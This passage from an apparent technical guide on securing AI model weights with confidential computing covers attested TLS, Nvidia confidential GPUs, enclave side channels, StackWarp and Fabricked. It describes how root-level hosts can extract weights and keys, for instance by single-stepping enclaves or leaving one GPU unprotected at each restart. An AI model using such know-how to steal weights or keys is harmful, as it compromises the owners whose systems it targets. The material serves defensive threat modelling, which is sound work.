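Sardar and his co-authors want attestation to happen after the handshake instead of during it. The two sides set up an ordinary TLS connection, in which the server proves its name with a certificate. The client then asks for an attestation report, and the server ties it to a secret derived from the finished connection. A host in the middle has two connections with two different secrets, so a report made for one fails on the other. A report made during the handshake can't be tied to the connection in this way, because the keys that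 will protect the client's data depend on handshake messages that the server hasn't yet sent. The client can also ask for a new report later, for example after a firmware update.

Sardar (2026) reports in *Formal Analysis of Attested TLS* that there were no known attacks on this design by April 2026. However, he is one of its designers, and its formal analysis wasn't finished. The published results on relay attacks also cover only cases in which the TEE is the server. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, the loader is the client because it contacts the KMS, so the company can't assume that either the attacks or the fix carry over unchanged.

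*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) describes *TLSLatch*, which instead attests that the server's contribution to the current connection's keys came from inside the TEE. *TLSLatch* holds back outgoing data until the client has verified this. The server still proves its name separately, and its software needs no changes.

The KMS can't determine from either approach who has physical control of the server. *TEE Anchor* (2026) argues that diversion is dangerous only if it leads to a machine that someone can physically attack, so it adds a proof of which organisation the machine belongs to. This would stop an attacker who runs the loader on a server in a private laboratory, but not one who works for the organisation that gives the proof.

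The company could do something similar by itself on AMD hardware, where each chip signs with its own key. The KMS would accept reports only from the chip in the rented server. (Intel's original signature scheme for SGX was designed to hide which chip in a group had signed, which made this impossible.) But the company has to learn from the provider which chip is in its server. Sardar observes that in public clouds the provider is the only source for a machine's location, and that customers also trust it for the machine's identity. As of July 2025, Microsoft's customers couldn't fetch the raw attestation evidence directly, while those of AWS and Google could.

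The company's KMS can verify independently that the approved loader is running on patched hardware, but it has to trust the provider's claim that this hardware is in a guarded data centre. The company's draft therefore needs to add that claim to its list of trust assumptions.

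## Bringing the GPU inside the protected boundary

The loader now has the key and runs on a processor the company has verified, but it still has to send the decrypted weights to eight GPUs, 17.5 GB to each. On an ordinary server, the host controls the GPUs and the PCIe bus connected to them.

### Why protecting the processor isn't enough

SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP protect the processor and its memory. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) explains that they treat attached devices as untrusted and don't let them read protected memory. The guest has to put data for a device in a shared buffer, which the host can also read. This is safe for a disk or a network card, because the guest can encrypt the data first and the device only has to store or forward it. But a GPU has to compute with the weights, so it needs them unencrypted.

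An attacker with root could record the weights as they cross the PCIe bus or read them from the GPU afterwards. According to Gu and colleagues, administrators of an ordinary host can read and change a GPU's memory and control registers through address ranges that the GPU exposes on the bus. They also cite earlier work in which researchers reconstructed models by watching memory and PCIe traffic. With SGX, the GPU's driver is also exposed because it runs in the host's operating system. A threat model that covers only an SGX enclave would therefore leave out the GPUs, which together hold a complete second copy of the weights.

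### Two ways to include a GPU

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two designs. In one, the GPU has its own TEE. It decrypts the weights inside its own memory, blocks debugging, and signs attestation reports. The KMS can release the key directly to this GPU, so the programs on the processor only forward encrypted data and need no TEE. In the other, the loader decrypts the weights in a confidential virtual machine, encrypts them again with a key it shares with the GPU, and sends them to the GPU. This design needs a TEE on both the processor and the GPU.

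In the other design, the GPU has no TEE, and the server attaches it to the processor's TEE. The processor or the hypervisor ensures that only the TEE can use the GPU, for example by reserving certain processor cores for this. If a whole virtual machine is the TEE, the GPU can simply belong to that machine. Either way, the weights cross the PCIe bus unencrypted, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that the design is "not airtight". If the hypervisor enforces the access rule, the design also fails under the company's draft, as Nitro does. (A later section considers masking the weights before sending them to an unprotected GPU.)

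| Location of the weights | TEE on the GPU only | TEEs on processor and GPU | TEE on the processor only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud storage | Encrypted | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Main memory | Encrypted | Plain to the loader, encrypted to the host | Plain to the loader, encrypted to the host |
| PCIe bus | Encrypted | Encrypted with a new key | Plain |
| GPU memory | Plain to the GPU, closed to the host | Plain to the GPU, closed to the host | Plain, and closed to the host only if separate isolation works |

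Nvidia's confidential GPUs use the version with two TEEs. Gu and colleagues note that the GPU's protection can't operate without a confidential virtual machine, which has full power to configure the GPU. An attacker who takes over the virtual machine can therefore get the weights even if the GPUs have no flaws. The eight GPUs also add Nvidia's driver and their own hardware and firmware to the company's TCB. If a GPU fetched its own key, the guest's kernel would no longer be part of the TCB.

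### Nvidia's confidential mode

Nvidia introduced its confidential mode in its Hopper GPUs, including the H100 and H200, and kept it in its Blackwell GPUs, including the B200. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes how the mode works. The CPU must support Intel TDX or AMD SEV, and Nvidia recommends SEV-SNP for AMD machines. The host switches the mode on and resets the GPU, which then starts only firmware that Nvidia has signed and blocks the host from a protected region of GPU memory. Next, the driver in the virtual machine and the firmware in the GPU agree on a shared secret. On an H100, they derive 44 keys from it for different kinds of traffic.

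To send weights, the driver encrypts them and places the ciphertext in a shared area of main memory called a bounce buffer. The GPU fetches the ciphertext, checks that nobody has altered it, and decrypts it into the protected region. Both sides count their messages and include the count in the encryption, so the GPU rejects an old message if the host resends it.

On Blackwell, the PCIe link can encrypt the traffic, which makes bounce buffers unnecessary. The CPU and any switch between it and the GPU must support this too. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, that support wasn't yet available for the system it tested in 2026.

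Confidential mode also restricts other ways of accessing the GPU. Servers usually have a small management computer that technicians can log into remotely, and this mode lets it read only basic information about the GPU's health. The mode also disables JTAG, a standard interface for debugging chips, and the performance counters, which could reveal what the GPU is doing. Developers who need the counters can use a separate mode, DevTools, which makes them readable while keeping the encryption on.

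The company could use a GPU in DevTools mode without realizing it. In full confidential mode, the driver refuses to run any work until the user or Nvidia's attestation software marks the GPU as ready. In DevTools mode, the GPU is already marked as ready, which Nvidia (2025) lists as a known issue in its release notes. The loader would therefore run normally, and only attestation would reveal the wrong mode.

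### How much outsiders have confirmed

Much of this system is closed, so Gu and colleagues tested what they could on one H100 attached to an AMD machine. They read every address in the GPU's 16 MB register range, about 4.2 million reads. In normal mode, 7.94% of the reads returned a value other than zero or an error, compared with 0.02% (1,042 registers) in confidential mode. The firewall blocks most access, but outsiders don't know what every remaining register does.

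They also traced the messages between driver and GPU. The contents of commands to the GPU's control processor were encrypted, but the headers were not. A host can therefore see when the driver sends commands, and it may be able to repeat, reorder or drop some of them.

The weights travel through CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on GPUs, whose main components are closed-source. Gu and colleagues couldn't determine whether this path keeps data secret and unaltered, so they describe only how they think it must work. In *Benchmarking*, Asad and Grunseid of Confidential.ai copied 8.25 GiB from a B200 to the virtual machine and recorded calls that decrypted 8.44 GiB, so most of the data was evidently encrypted on the way. But they measured traffic leaving the GPU, whereas the weights travel towards it, and the test doesn't show whether the software handles its keys properly. The company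 therefore still relies mainly on Nvidia's assurances for its most important transfer.

### Attesting the GPU

A GPU signs its own attestation report, separate from the CPU's. During manufacture, Nvidia burns a secret into each chip. When the GPU starts, it derives an attestation key from this secret and measurements of its firmware. A chain of five certificates connects that key to Nvidia.

Gu and colleagues describe how a verifier inside the virtual machine checks the GPU:

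1. It collects the certificates from the GPU and the driver, but uses its own copy of Nvidia's root certificate in case the driver has supplied a false one.
2. It asks an Nvidia service whether any of the certificates has been revoked.
3. It gets a report from the GPU with 64 records, which contain hashes of components such as firmware and settings.
4. It downloads the correct values for that driver and firmware from another Nvidia service and compares them with the report.

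The verifier also sends a nonce for the GPU's report, as it does for the processor's (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026, *ENCLAVEX*). The company's list of trusted parties should include the Nvidia services that supply the correct values and the revocation status.

Because the verifier runs inside the virtual machine, the company's KMS doesn't automatically receive the result. In EnclaveX, a module in the guest's kernel collects the reports from the virtual machine and the GPU and sends both to a key service. That service also checks a hash of the AI program before it releases any secrets. The company's KMS could do the same with one processor report and eight GPU reports.

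The GPUs in those reports must also be the ones that will receive the weights. A genuine GPU report could come from another machine, so the KMS relies on the measured software in the guest to collect reports only from the guest's own GPUs. An attacker with a stolen processor key could fake that guest, as a later section explains.

### Whether GPU memory is encrypted

Descriptions of the same hardware disagree about whether GPU memory is encrypted. *Benchmarking* states that the weights stay encrypted there, and Biderman, Narayan and Ré state in *Mind the Trust Gap* that all code and data on an H100 are encrypted, including in its memory. But Gu and colleagues state that code and data must be unencrypted in the GPU's memory while it works. The protection comes from the firewall that keeps the host out and from rules that stop the GPU's computing units from accessing memory outside the protected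 region.

The account by Gu and colleagues is more convincing because they studied the security mechanisms in detail, while the other two works mainly measured speed. It also fits Nvidia's release notes, in which Nvidia states that the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition encrypts traffic to its external memory chips but makes no such claim for Hopper GPUs or the B200. The company's threat model should therefore describe the weights in an H100, H200 or B200 as access-controlled, not encrypted.

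If the firewall works, an attacker with root can't read the weights in either case. If it has a flaw that lets the host read the protected region, the attacker gets the weights unencrypted. Someone who could probe an H100's memory would also find them unencrypted, but the memory chips sit in the same package as the GPU's processor. Gu and colleagues consider this attack difficult and likely to destroy the chip, and they leave it out of scope.

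Nvidia's documents differ on physical attacks. Nertney and Mandakolathur treat basic ones as in scope, including interposers on the PCIe bus and on main memory. Nvidia's reference architecture, discussed earlier, excludes all physical attacks, so a provider that promises "Nvidia's threat model" should have to say which document it means.

### Links between GPUs

Tensor parallelism, a common way to divide a model, gives each GPU a slice of every large matrix. The GPUs calculate partial results, then exchange and add them many times for each token. This traffic travels over NVLink, Nvidia's direct connection between GPUs, and on larger servers it passes through chips called NVSwitches. Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave the security of these connections out of scope, so their design doesn't show whether the company's setup is secure.

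On Hopper, an eight-GPU server uses a mode called Protected PCIe, which encrypts PCIe traffic but not NVLink traffic. The host assigns all eight GPUs and four NVSwitches to one virtual machine. Nvidia says it left out NVLink encryption to improve performance, and that attestation in this mode covers the switches as well as the GPUs.

Blackwell GPUs encrypt NVLink traffic too. In August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur described a mode with up to eight Blackwell GPUs in one virtual machine, but Nvidia's release notes from the same month still allowed only one. *Benchmarking* later tested all eight with encryption on. According to a reply on Nvidia's developer forum, in *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, the encryption runs at or near the link's full speed. *Benchmarking* found that bandwidth fell by 10 to 18% and the delay for small messages rose from 3.7 to 14.5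 microseconds. For the next generation, Nvidia promises in *Confidential AI Solutions* that Vera Rubin NVL72 will run at close to unencrypted speed across a whole rack.

With tensor parallelism, unencrypted NVLink doesn't necessarily expose the weights, since each GPU can receive its slice over the encrypted PCIe bus. But if the loader sends the weights to one GPU, which then passes them to the others, they cross NVLink unencrypted. The partial results that the GPUs exchange are also sensitive. They reveal information about customers' prompts, and someone who recorded enough of them would see the inputs and outputs of small parts of the network. The weights would probably be much easier to reconstruct from these than from the model's final answers.

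Reading this traffic should require physical access to the server, because the attested virtual machine controls the switches. The company should choose Blackwell if its threat model includes a technician with a probe. Hopper may be acceptable if the threat model excludes all physical attacks.

### What the protection costs

Published measurements of the slowdown range from zero to more than 50%. *Benchmarking* used a server with two Intel Xeon 6767P processors and eight B200s. Asad and Grunseid ran each test with and without confidential computing on the same machine. Schambach and colleagues used one H200 NVL with Intel TDX, and Biderman and colleagues used an H100 with SEV-SNP on Microsoft Azure.

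| Source | GPUs | Model and workload | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Benchmarking* | Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, prompts of 1,024 tokens, answers of 2,048 | About 3% |
| *Benchmarking* | Four B200s | Same | 1.5% |
| *Benchmarking* | Eight B200s | Same, but answers of 256 tokens | 14.4% |
| *Benchmarking* | One B200, standard software | Qwen3-8B | 34–39% |
| *Benchmarking* | One B200, adapted software | Qwen2.5-72B, various lengths | Median 1.2%, at most 6.5% |
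| Schambach and colleagues | One H200 NVL | Llama-3.1-8B, prompts and answers of 128 tokens | 35–63% |
| Biderman and colleagues | H100 | Models with 3 billion and 32 billion parameters | 22% and 0.3% |

Encryption makes each command from the processor to the GPU take longer, 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.45 on one B200, but barely slows the GPU's own calculations. In one test, the software sent about 185 commands for every step of text generation, so the delay added about 2.3 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.5. Software can avoid most of this delay by recording the commands once and replaying them as a single unit.

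Another delay comes from copying each new token back to the CPU. Standard software does this while the GPU starts the next step, but in confidential mode the GPU has to wait. Asad and Grunseid removed nearly all of this delay by moving the copying to a separate thread. On several GPUs, the remaining delay comes mainly from encrypted NVLink traffic while the model processes the prompt, so the delay per token is smaller for longer answers.

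Schambach and colleagues emphasise that EnclaveX has no measurable overhead, but they compare it with a virtual machine and GPU that are already confidential. The table shows the throughput overhead of that confidential setup over an ordinary one, which ranges from 63% for one request at a time to 35% for batches of 64. The small model and short answers probably explain much of the difference from the best B200 results, because fixed delays take up a larger share of each step. An overhead figure is of little use without the model, the workload and the software version. Nvidia also reports "minimal performance overheads" for Qwen 3.5 on Blackwell, which is plausible, but Nvidia sells the hardware.

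None of these tests exactly matches the company's setup of a 70-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs. The closest results suggest a slowdown of a few percent on B200s with adapted software, and perhaps more than 10% if most answers are short. Loading the model is also slower. *Benchmarking* measured encrypted PCIe transfers at between 3.5 and about 10 GB per second in different tests. At those speeds, each GPU would take between about two and five seconds to load its 17.5 GB share if all eight load at once, which matters little for a server that restarts once a week.

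### Reviewing the eight-GPU case

Gu and colleagues tested the security of a single GPU, and *Benchmarking* explicitly takes the protection of its eight GPUs as given. A reviewer of the company's threat model should therefore ask how the eight-GPU setup works in detail:

- Which GPUs and which mode does the provider use? "Confidential GPUs" could mean Hopper with plain NVLink traffic or Blackwell with encrypted traffic.
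- Does the KMS require a valid report from every GPU, and from all four switches on Hopper?
- When does the loader attest the GPUs again? It should do so after any reset, before it sends weights.
- How does the system replace its encryption keys? In Hopper's Protected PCIe mode, it can do so only by restarting the virtual machine. Nvidia warns that an attacker could otherwise collect ciphertext and try to break the key.
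- Who can log into the virtual machine? Schambach and colleagues point out that an administrator of Kubernetes can open a session inside a confidential virtual machine and act as root there. EnclaveX gives keys only to the attested program and disables memory dumps, but the simplest remedy is to keep such administrators out.

The reviewer should also ask what happens if one GPU isn't in confidential mode, because the host can change the mode separately on each GPU. If the host leaves it off on the fifth GPU, the other seven reports are still valid, and a loader that checks only some of the GPUs may send the fifth its 17.5 GB slice without protection. An attacker with root could then read the slice and copy it over the 10 Gbit/s link in 14 seconds.

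One slice of every matrix isn't a working model, but the attacker could leave a different GPU unprotected at each restart and have all eight slices after eight restarts. Nvidia supports Hopper's eight-GPU mode only with the complete set of GPUs and switches. The host might ignore that requirement, so the KMS should withhold the key unless all eight reports are valid.

Switching the mode off later wouldn't expose weights that a GPU has already loaded. The change takes effect only after a reset, and the GPU deletes its keys and wipes its memory before the host can see that memory again.

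The company could also avoid tensor parallelism by running a separate copy of the model on each of the server's eight GPUs. A B200 has about 183 GB of usable memory, enough for the 140 GB of weights and some working data. The GPUs would then exchange no partial results over NVLink. However, each GPU would hold the complete model, so the attacker would need only one unprotected GPU and one restart to steal it.

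## What a hostile host can still learn or change through software

When all eight GPU reports are valid and the loader has put the weights in place, an attacker with root on the host can't read the memory of the virtual machine or the GPUs. But the host still schedules the virtual machine, assigns its memory and delivers its interrupts, and an attacker can use these powers to learn secrets through side channels. Intel leaves it to the developer to handle such leaks, so the company running the model has to decide how. Some processor flaws have also let a host change what a protected program does.

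### Page tables and single steps

On an ordinary shared server, a side-channel attacker is usually another tenant, who might time their own memory accesses to guess which data a neighbour has just used. Other programs disturb these measurements, and the neighbour's program runs too fast to follow one instruction at a time. An attacker with root can avoid this interference and follow the program instruction by instruction.

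The host can learn which memory pages an enclave uses because it controls the page tables. It can remove a 4 KB page and detect when the enclave next tries to use it. Suppose a decryption routine processes a secret key one bit at a time and calls a multiplication function only when the bit is 1. If that function has a page to itself, the order in which the enclave uses its pages reveals the key. *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (Spielman, Oswald and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier attacks that extracted text, images and complete cryptographic keys from enclaves in this way.

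Page tracking can't show how often a loop ran if the loop stays within one page, because the processor caches the page's location and the enclave stops only once. The host can get this count by controlling interrupts. SGX-Step, a free tool, uses the processor's timer to interrupt an enclave after every instruction, and the host then checks which pages that instruction used. The host doesn't see the data, but it learns exactly how many instructions the enclave ran on each page. If one path through a function takes 17 instructions and another takes 18, the host can tell which path the enclave took.

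The host can also measure how long each instruction takes. *OBELIX* (Wichelmann, Rabich and colleagues, 2025) notes that single-stepping lets an attacker exploit some small leaks with a single measurement, which ordinary cache attacks can't do.

Confidential virtual machines have the same weakness. Researchers have built a single-stepping tool for AMD SEV. Intel TDX includes a countermeasure that lets the guest run a random number of instructions after an interrupt, but researchers still published single-stepping attacks on TDX in 2024. As of 2025, Wichelmann and colleagues knew of no proposed countermeasure for SEV.

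### Recovering weights from activation functions

Spielman and colleagues used SGX-Step to extract the weights of a small neural network from an SGX enclave. Their attacker has root access, knows the enclave's code and the network's architecture, and can choose the network's inputs. The attacker doesn't need physical access or the network's outputs.

The network predicts insurance costs from 11 numbers. Its first layer has 100 neurons, each of which multiplies the inputs by its weights and adds a secret number called the bias:

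s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₁x₁₁ + b

The neuron then passes s through an activation function, here the exponential eˢ, which lets the network represent more than straight-line relationships. Intel's SGX library calculates eˢ in different ways for different ranges of s. If s is greater than about 88.72, the result is too large to store, and the function returns after only 17 instructions. A host that counts instructions therefore learns whether s is above this threshold.

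If an attacker finds inputs that put s exactly on a threshold, the attacker knows s, and the formula becomes an equation for the weights and the bias. Each neuron has 12 unknowns, so 12 suitable equations are enough to solve for them.

The first layer has 1,200 parameters (1,100 weights and 100 biases). After a short calibration, Spielman and colleagues needed about 20 runs of the network per parameter to get an average error below 1%. With 55 runs they reached the precision limit of the 32-bit numbers the network uses. The whole layer would therefore take 24,000 runs at the lower precision or 66,000 at the higher. In a log printed in the paper, 1,439 runs took 953 seconds. At that rate, the attack would take about four and a half hours at the lower precision or twelve hours at the higher. Earlier attacks that train a copy on a model's answers need around 100 queries per parameter, as well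 as the model's confidence scores.

At 20 runs per parameter, the average error was 0.008 but the largest was 4.5. At 55 runs, the largest was still 0.15. For comparison, the one neuron whose true parameters appear in the paper has values between −0.29 and 0.15. A copy made with 20 runs per parameter would therefore have mostly accurate weights and a few useless ones. Collecting three extra equations per neuron reduced the largest error by 28% in one test.

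The attack recovered much less from deeper layers. Spielman and colleagues tried it on a second network, which multiplies two numbers and uses the sigmoid activation function. They recovered its first layer, but in the second layer they couldn't determine the signs needed to solve the equations. A sigmoid's output is always between 0 and 1, so an attacker has little control over the numbers that reach the next layer.

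The remedy is to write activation functions that execute the same instructions and access the same memory whatever the input. Cryptographic libraries have done this for years, but machine learning libraries mostly haven't. Spielman and colleagues examined several and found that PyTorch's sigmoid function leaked. Its softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities, was safe only if the processor reported support for certain fast instructions. In an SGX enclave that report usually comes from the host, which could falsely deny support to make PyTorch use the leaky version. Another function, in a small version of TensorFlow, leaked only under some compiler optimisation settings, so a developer who checks only the source code could miss the leak.

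Limiting the range of inputs or the number of queries would also make the attack harder. Spielman and colleagues regard these limits as extra precautions because a developer might forget them.

### Large language models

Spielman and colleagues leave transformers, the type of network behind language models, to future work. Transformers also use activation functions based on exponentials, so one running on a CPU could have the same kind of leak. Several obstacles make the attack unlikely to work on the company's 70-billion-parameter model.

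Two of them also apply to the floating-point attack described earlier: the model's calculations run on GPUs, and an attacker can't freely choose the numbers that go into them. SGX-Step interrupts a CPU, and the study doesn't show that a host can stop a confidential GPU after each instruction. Transformers also rescale their numbers between layers, which would make a threshold such as 88.72 hard to reach. Even if the attack worked on every layer, at 20 runs per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters would require 1.4 trillion runs.

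The result is much more relevant to a small model that runs entirely in an enclave, such as one that scores insurance claims or detects fraud. Such a model may have only a few thousand parameters, and its inputs are often ordinary numbers that an attacker can choose.

The company's virtual machine also does some work on the CPU, including splitting customers' text into tokens. To do this, the program looks up pieces of text in a table, so which memory pages it uses may depend on what the customer wrote. This doesn't put the weights at risk, but it might expose the clinic's letters.

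### HyperTheft and repeated ciphertext

Memory encryption creates another side channel. In newer TEEs, the same content at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. AMD SEV stops the host from changing a guest's memory but, according to Wichelmann and colleagues, lets it read the ciphertext. An attacker who sees the same ciphertext after two writes to an address can tell that the program wrote the same value twice.

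*HyperTheft* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses these repetitions to steal a neural network's functionality. The weights don't change while the network runs, so writing them produces no useful pattern. But the network keeps writing intermediate results, which often repeat. For example, ReLU, a common activation function, turns every negative number into zero. Which results repeat depends partly on the weights.

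This pattern contains too little information to recover each weight. Yuan and colleagues instead trained a second network that takes a record of the repetitions and produces weights for a substitute model. The substitute should do the same task as the original, but with different weights and often a different architecture. The attacker trains the second network on other models and similar data, and never has to query the victim. For a model that chooses between two classes, recording a single run is enough.

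Yuan and colleagues generated more than 8,000 sets of weights this way, mostly for image classifiers, such as those that recognise digits or detect disease in chest X-rays. The reported accuracies of the generated weights were 77 to 97%, compared with 90 to 98% for the original classifiers. Guessing between two classes would be right about half the time. On a harder task with ten classes, a simple substitute reached only 68 to 73%, but 21 substitutes voting on each answer reached 91 to 94%.

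The results are a serious warning for anyone who runs a small classifier on such hardware, but weaker evidence about language models, because recognising one of two digits takes far less information than writing text. Yuan and colleagues rebuilt only the attention layers of the largest network, an image transformer, and treated the rest as public. They also simulated the most detailed recordings, because the tool that makes them on real SEV hardware didn't work with the firmware they needed.

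Later work has targeted other secrets. *Cipher Steal* (2025) recovers a neural network's inputs from repeated ciphertext, which would matter more to the clinic than to the company. *DNN Latency Sequencing* uses single-stepping to extract network architectures from SGX enclaves.

Intel TDX blocks the software version of this attack by returning zeros when the host tries to read a guest's memory. On hardware without such a block, Yuan and colleagues suggest adding tiny random changes to intermediate results so that they rarely repeat, though they didn't test how well this works. Most of the company's intermediate results stay in GPU memory, which the host can't read. If the company rents an AMD server, it should still ask whether the host can read the guest's ciphertext, because the same side channel can reveal cryptographic keys.

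### Why keys need protection before weights

How much damage a side channel can do depends on how fast it leaks and how large the secret is. If a secret has B bits and the channel leaks r useful bits a second, stealing it takes

t = B/r

The table compares an assumed rate of 1,000 bits a second with the rate of the activation-function attack. Each run in the attack's search gives the answer to one yes-or-no question, so 1,439 runs in 953 seconds give at most about 1.5 bits a second.

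| Secret | Size | Time at 1,000 bits a second | Time at 1.5 bits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key to the weights | 256 bits | A quarter of a second | 3 minutes |
| A patient's letter of 3,000 characters | 24,000 bits | 24 seconds | 4.4 hours |
| The model's output matrix W | 2.1 GB | 194 days | About 350 years |
| All the weights | 140 GB | 35 years | About 23,500 years |

Leaking the weights takes about 4.4 billion times as long as leaking the key. Storing them at four bits per weight would only cut the 35 years to about nine. To get the full file within one year, the attacker would need a channel that leaks 35,500 bits a second without errors.

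The key is also easier to steal because the attacker doesn't need all of it. An attacker who has 200 of the 256 bits can try the 2⁵⁶ possibilities for the rest. At a billion attempts a second, that takes up to 2.3 years on one machine or 20 hours on a thousand. The host already has the encrypted weights, so it can decrypt them once it has the key.

The company should therefore first harden the code that handles keys, starting with the program that decrypts the weights. That program should use the processor's built-in encryption instructions, which avoid lookup tables. It should also erase the data key as soon as it finishes, so that the key is in memory for minutes instead of a week.

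The same applies to keys that protect copies of the weights in transit. The loader's temporary private key decrypts the KMS's reply. The GPU driver holds keys for the traffic to each GPU, and the host can record both the reply and this traffic. An attacker who saved the encrypted weights on their way to the GPUs and later learned the driver's keys could decrypt them without the data key.

The code that handles customers' text comes next, since a letter is small enough to leak in seconds. The code that multiplies the weights can come later, because it is the largest and most performance-sensitive part of the system and a slow leak from it does the least harm. This order wouldn't suit the insurance network above, because its 1,200 parameters of 32 bits each total only 38,400 bits and could also leak quickly.

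### Defences and what they cost

Constant-access code is the standard defence. The program runs the same instructions and uses the same memory addresses whatever the secret is. For example, an ordinary program might calculate a if a secret bit m is 1 and b if it is 0. A constant-access version calculates both and then combines them:

r = ma + (1 − m)b

Constant-access code, which reads and writes the same memory locations whatever the secret input, adds little work to a short function. It can add a great deal to a lookup in a large table, because the program has to read every entry to hide which one it needs. Looking up one token in a table with 128,000 rows of 8,192 numbers normally means reading 16 KB, but a version that hides the token would read all 2.1 GB. Writing constant-access code also takes expert knowledge, and a compiler may turn it back into code that leaks, so someone has to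 check the compiled program.

Constant-access code can still leak secrets on hardware that exposes ciphertext. Such code often writes a value back whether or not it has changed. The host sees the same write each time but can check whether the ciphertext changed, and so may learn the secret bit that determined the change. To prevent this, the program can mix a new random number into the data before each write or store the data at a new address. Wichelmann and colleagues report that applying such methods to existing programs takes extensive changes and bookkeeping.

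Intel's AEX-Notify defends against single-stepping by notifying an SGX enclave when it has been interrupted, so that the enclave can load the pages it needs before it continues. The enclave should then run several instructions before the next interrupt, which prevents the host from counting them exactly. AEX-Notify works only on recent processors and only for enclaves that opt in, and it doesn't stop the host from learning which pages an enclave uses. Spielman and colleagues conclude that it would stop their attack from counting instructions but can't fully prevent the attack. The company can't use AEX-Notify because it applies only to SGX, and the serving stack runs in a confidential virtual machine.

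Obelix, a tool by Wichelmann and colleagues, tries to hide everything at once, the code as well as the data. It divides a program into small blocks that look the same to a host that counts and times their instructions. It stores these blocks and the program's data in oblivious RAM, which conceals which item the program is accessing. The simplest kind of oblivious RAM reads every item and discards all but one. A faster kind arranges the items in a tree, reads one path through it for each access, and moves the accessed item to a random place. Obelix also makes ciphertexts change with every write. An older tool, Obfuscuro, used a similar design, but its blocks had different numbers of instructions, so a host could tell them apart by single-stepping the program.

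Wichelmann and colleagues built Obelix as a compiler extension, so developers can use it without knowing about side channels. They acknowledge that it slows programs considerably. Obelix also does little to protect the company's weights, because a model like the one in the example reads all of them in the same order for every token, so the order reveals nothing. Obelix is better suited to a small program that handles keys.

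| Defence | What it hides | Main cost | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant-access code | Secret data, from page tracking and instruction counts | Expert work, and slow access to large tables | The code itself, and repeated ciphertext |
| Changing ciphertext | Repeated values | Extra work for every protected write | Page accesses and instruction counts |
| AEX-Notify | Exact instruction counts in SGX | A recent processor and an enclave that opts in | Page accesses |
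| Obelix | Data and code, from all of these | A considerable slowdown | Bugs in the program, and processor flaws |

Obelix excludes from its threat model attacks that exploit transient execution, in which a processor runs instructions early and later discards the results. Such attacks have read secrets directly out of enclaves, and stopping them requires an update from the processor's maker.

### StackWarp and the hypervisor's hidden setting

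The side channels described so far work on processors that function as designed, but StackWarp and Fabricked break the isolation that AMD promised for SEV-SNP. Careful programming can't repair the flaws they exploit. The arithmetic above doesn't apply either, because an attacker who takes control of the virtual machine can copy the weights at the full speed of the network link, which takes 112 seconds.

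A program keeps temporary data, and the addresses it should return to after each function, in an area of memory called the stack. A register called the stack pointer marks the current position. SEV-SNP protects a guest's registers, so a hypervisor shouldn't be able to change this pointer, but *StackWarp* (Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, 2026) shows that it can do so indirectly, through a part of the processor that speeds up stack operations. Zhang told The Hacker News that the hypervisor has an undocumented control bit that makes this possible. The attacker also has to run a program on the same processor core as the guest, using hyperthreading, which lets two programs share a core.

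AMD's design wrongly assumed that no setting the hypervisor controls could alter a guest's registers. A program with the wrong stack pointer may use the wrong data or return to the wrong place. CISPA's *StackWarp* (2026), a press release from Zhang's research centre, states that the flaw affects AMD processors from Zen 1 to Zen 5 and that exploiting it doesn't require reading the guest's unencrypted memory.

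A company that cares only about confidentiality still has to include the integrity of the running program in its threat model. CISPA lists successful attacks on OpenSSH (a program for logging in remotely), sudo (which gives a user administrator rights) and RSA keys. An attacker who logs into the company's virtual machine as an administrator can read the weights as easily as the loader can.

AMD's fix is a microcode update, which changes how the processor carries out its instructions and can be loaded without a restart. The KMS has to require it, as with other firmware updates. The attack needs hyperthreading, so the company could also ask for a server with it switched off. This would slow some CPU work, but the GPUs do most of the calculation.

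Before StackWarp, Zhang (2024) presented CacheWarp, a similar attack that he described as the first to break the integrity of SEV-SNP. It let the host discard the guest's writes before they reached main memory, so the guest continued with old values. Zhang used it to log in with a wrong password. As with StackWarp, AMD fixed the flaw with firmware and microcode updates.

### Fabricked and settings that change after attestation

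Fabricked, the April 2026 attack that lets a host switch on debug mode after attestation, targets AMD's Infinity Fabric, the network that connects the parts of the processor with each other and with memory. The attack gets past the KMS, which can check that debug mode is off when it releases the key but has to assume that the mode stays off while the guest runs.

Debug mode has a more direct effect than StackWarp because the host doesn't have to take over a program or guess a secret from its behaviour. Constant-access code would not have helped, because it hides how a program uses its data but leaves the data itself in memory.

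The KMS can require AMD's firmware fix, but a server that received the key before the update may already have exposed the weights. The company can't check this by requesting another report from the same unpatched machine, since Fabricked can forge that report too.

### Limiting the damage from the next flaw

The company can't test for unpublished flaws, but it can limit the number of programs an attacker could exploit. The loader needs neither OpenSSH nor sudo, so the company should leave both out of its image. This would have blocked the login attacks that CISPA demonstrated. The underlying flaw would remain, and an attacker could try to redirect the loader itself, but that would probably take more work than changing the outcome of a password check.

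A second server from another manufacturer, which an earlier section suggested as protection against outages, can make theft more likely if both servers hold the weights all the time. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance each year of knowing an unpublished flaw in AMD's isolation, and the same chance for Intel's. The yearly risk to the weights is then 5% with one server, but 9.75% with one of each if the flaws are independent, because a flaw in either is enough. The company should therefore keep the second server ready without the key, and have the KMS release the key only after the first server has shut down.

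## Deciding whether the adversary can touch the hardware

StackWarp and Fabricked run entirely in software, and AMD could fix both with updates. A technician who can open the rented server can also attack the data that travels over the motherboard's wires between the processor and the separate modules that hold main memory. An interposer, a small circuit that fits between the processor and a memory module, can record or change this traffic. The processor encrypts the traffic, but between autumn 2025 and September 2026 researchers published four attacks that succeeded anyway.

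### What the chip makers promise and exclude

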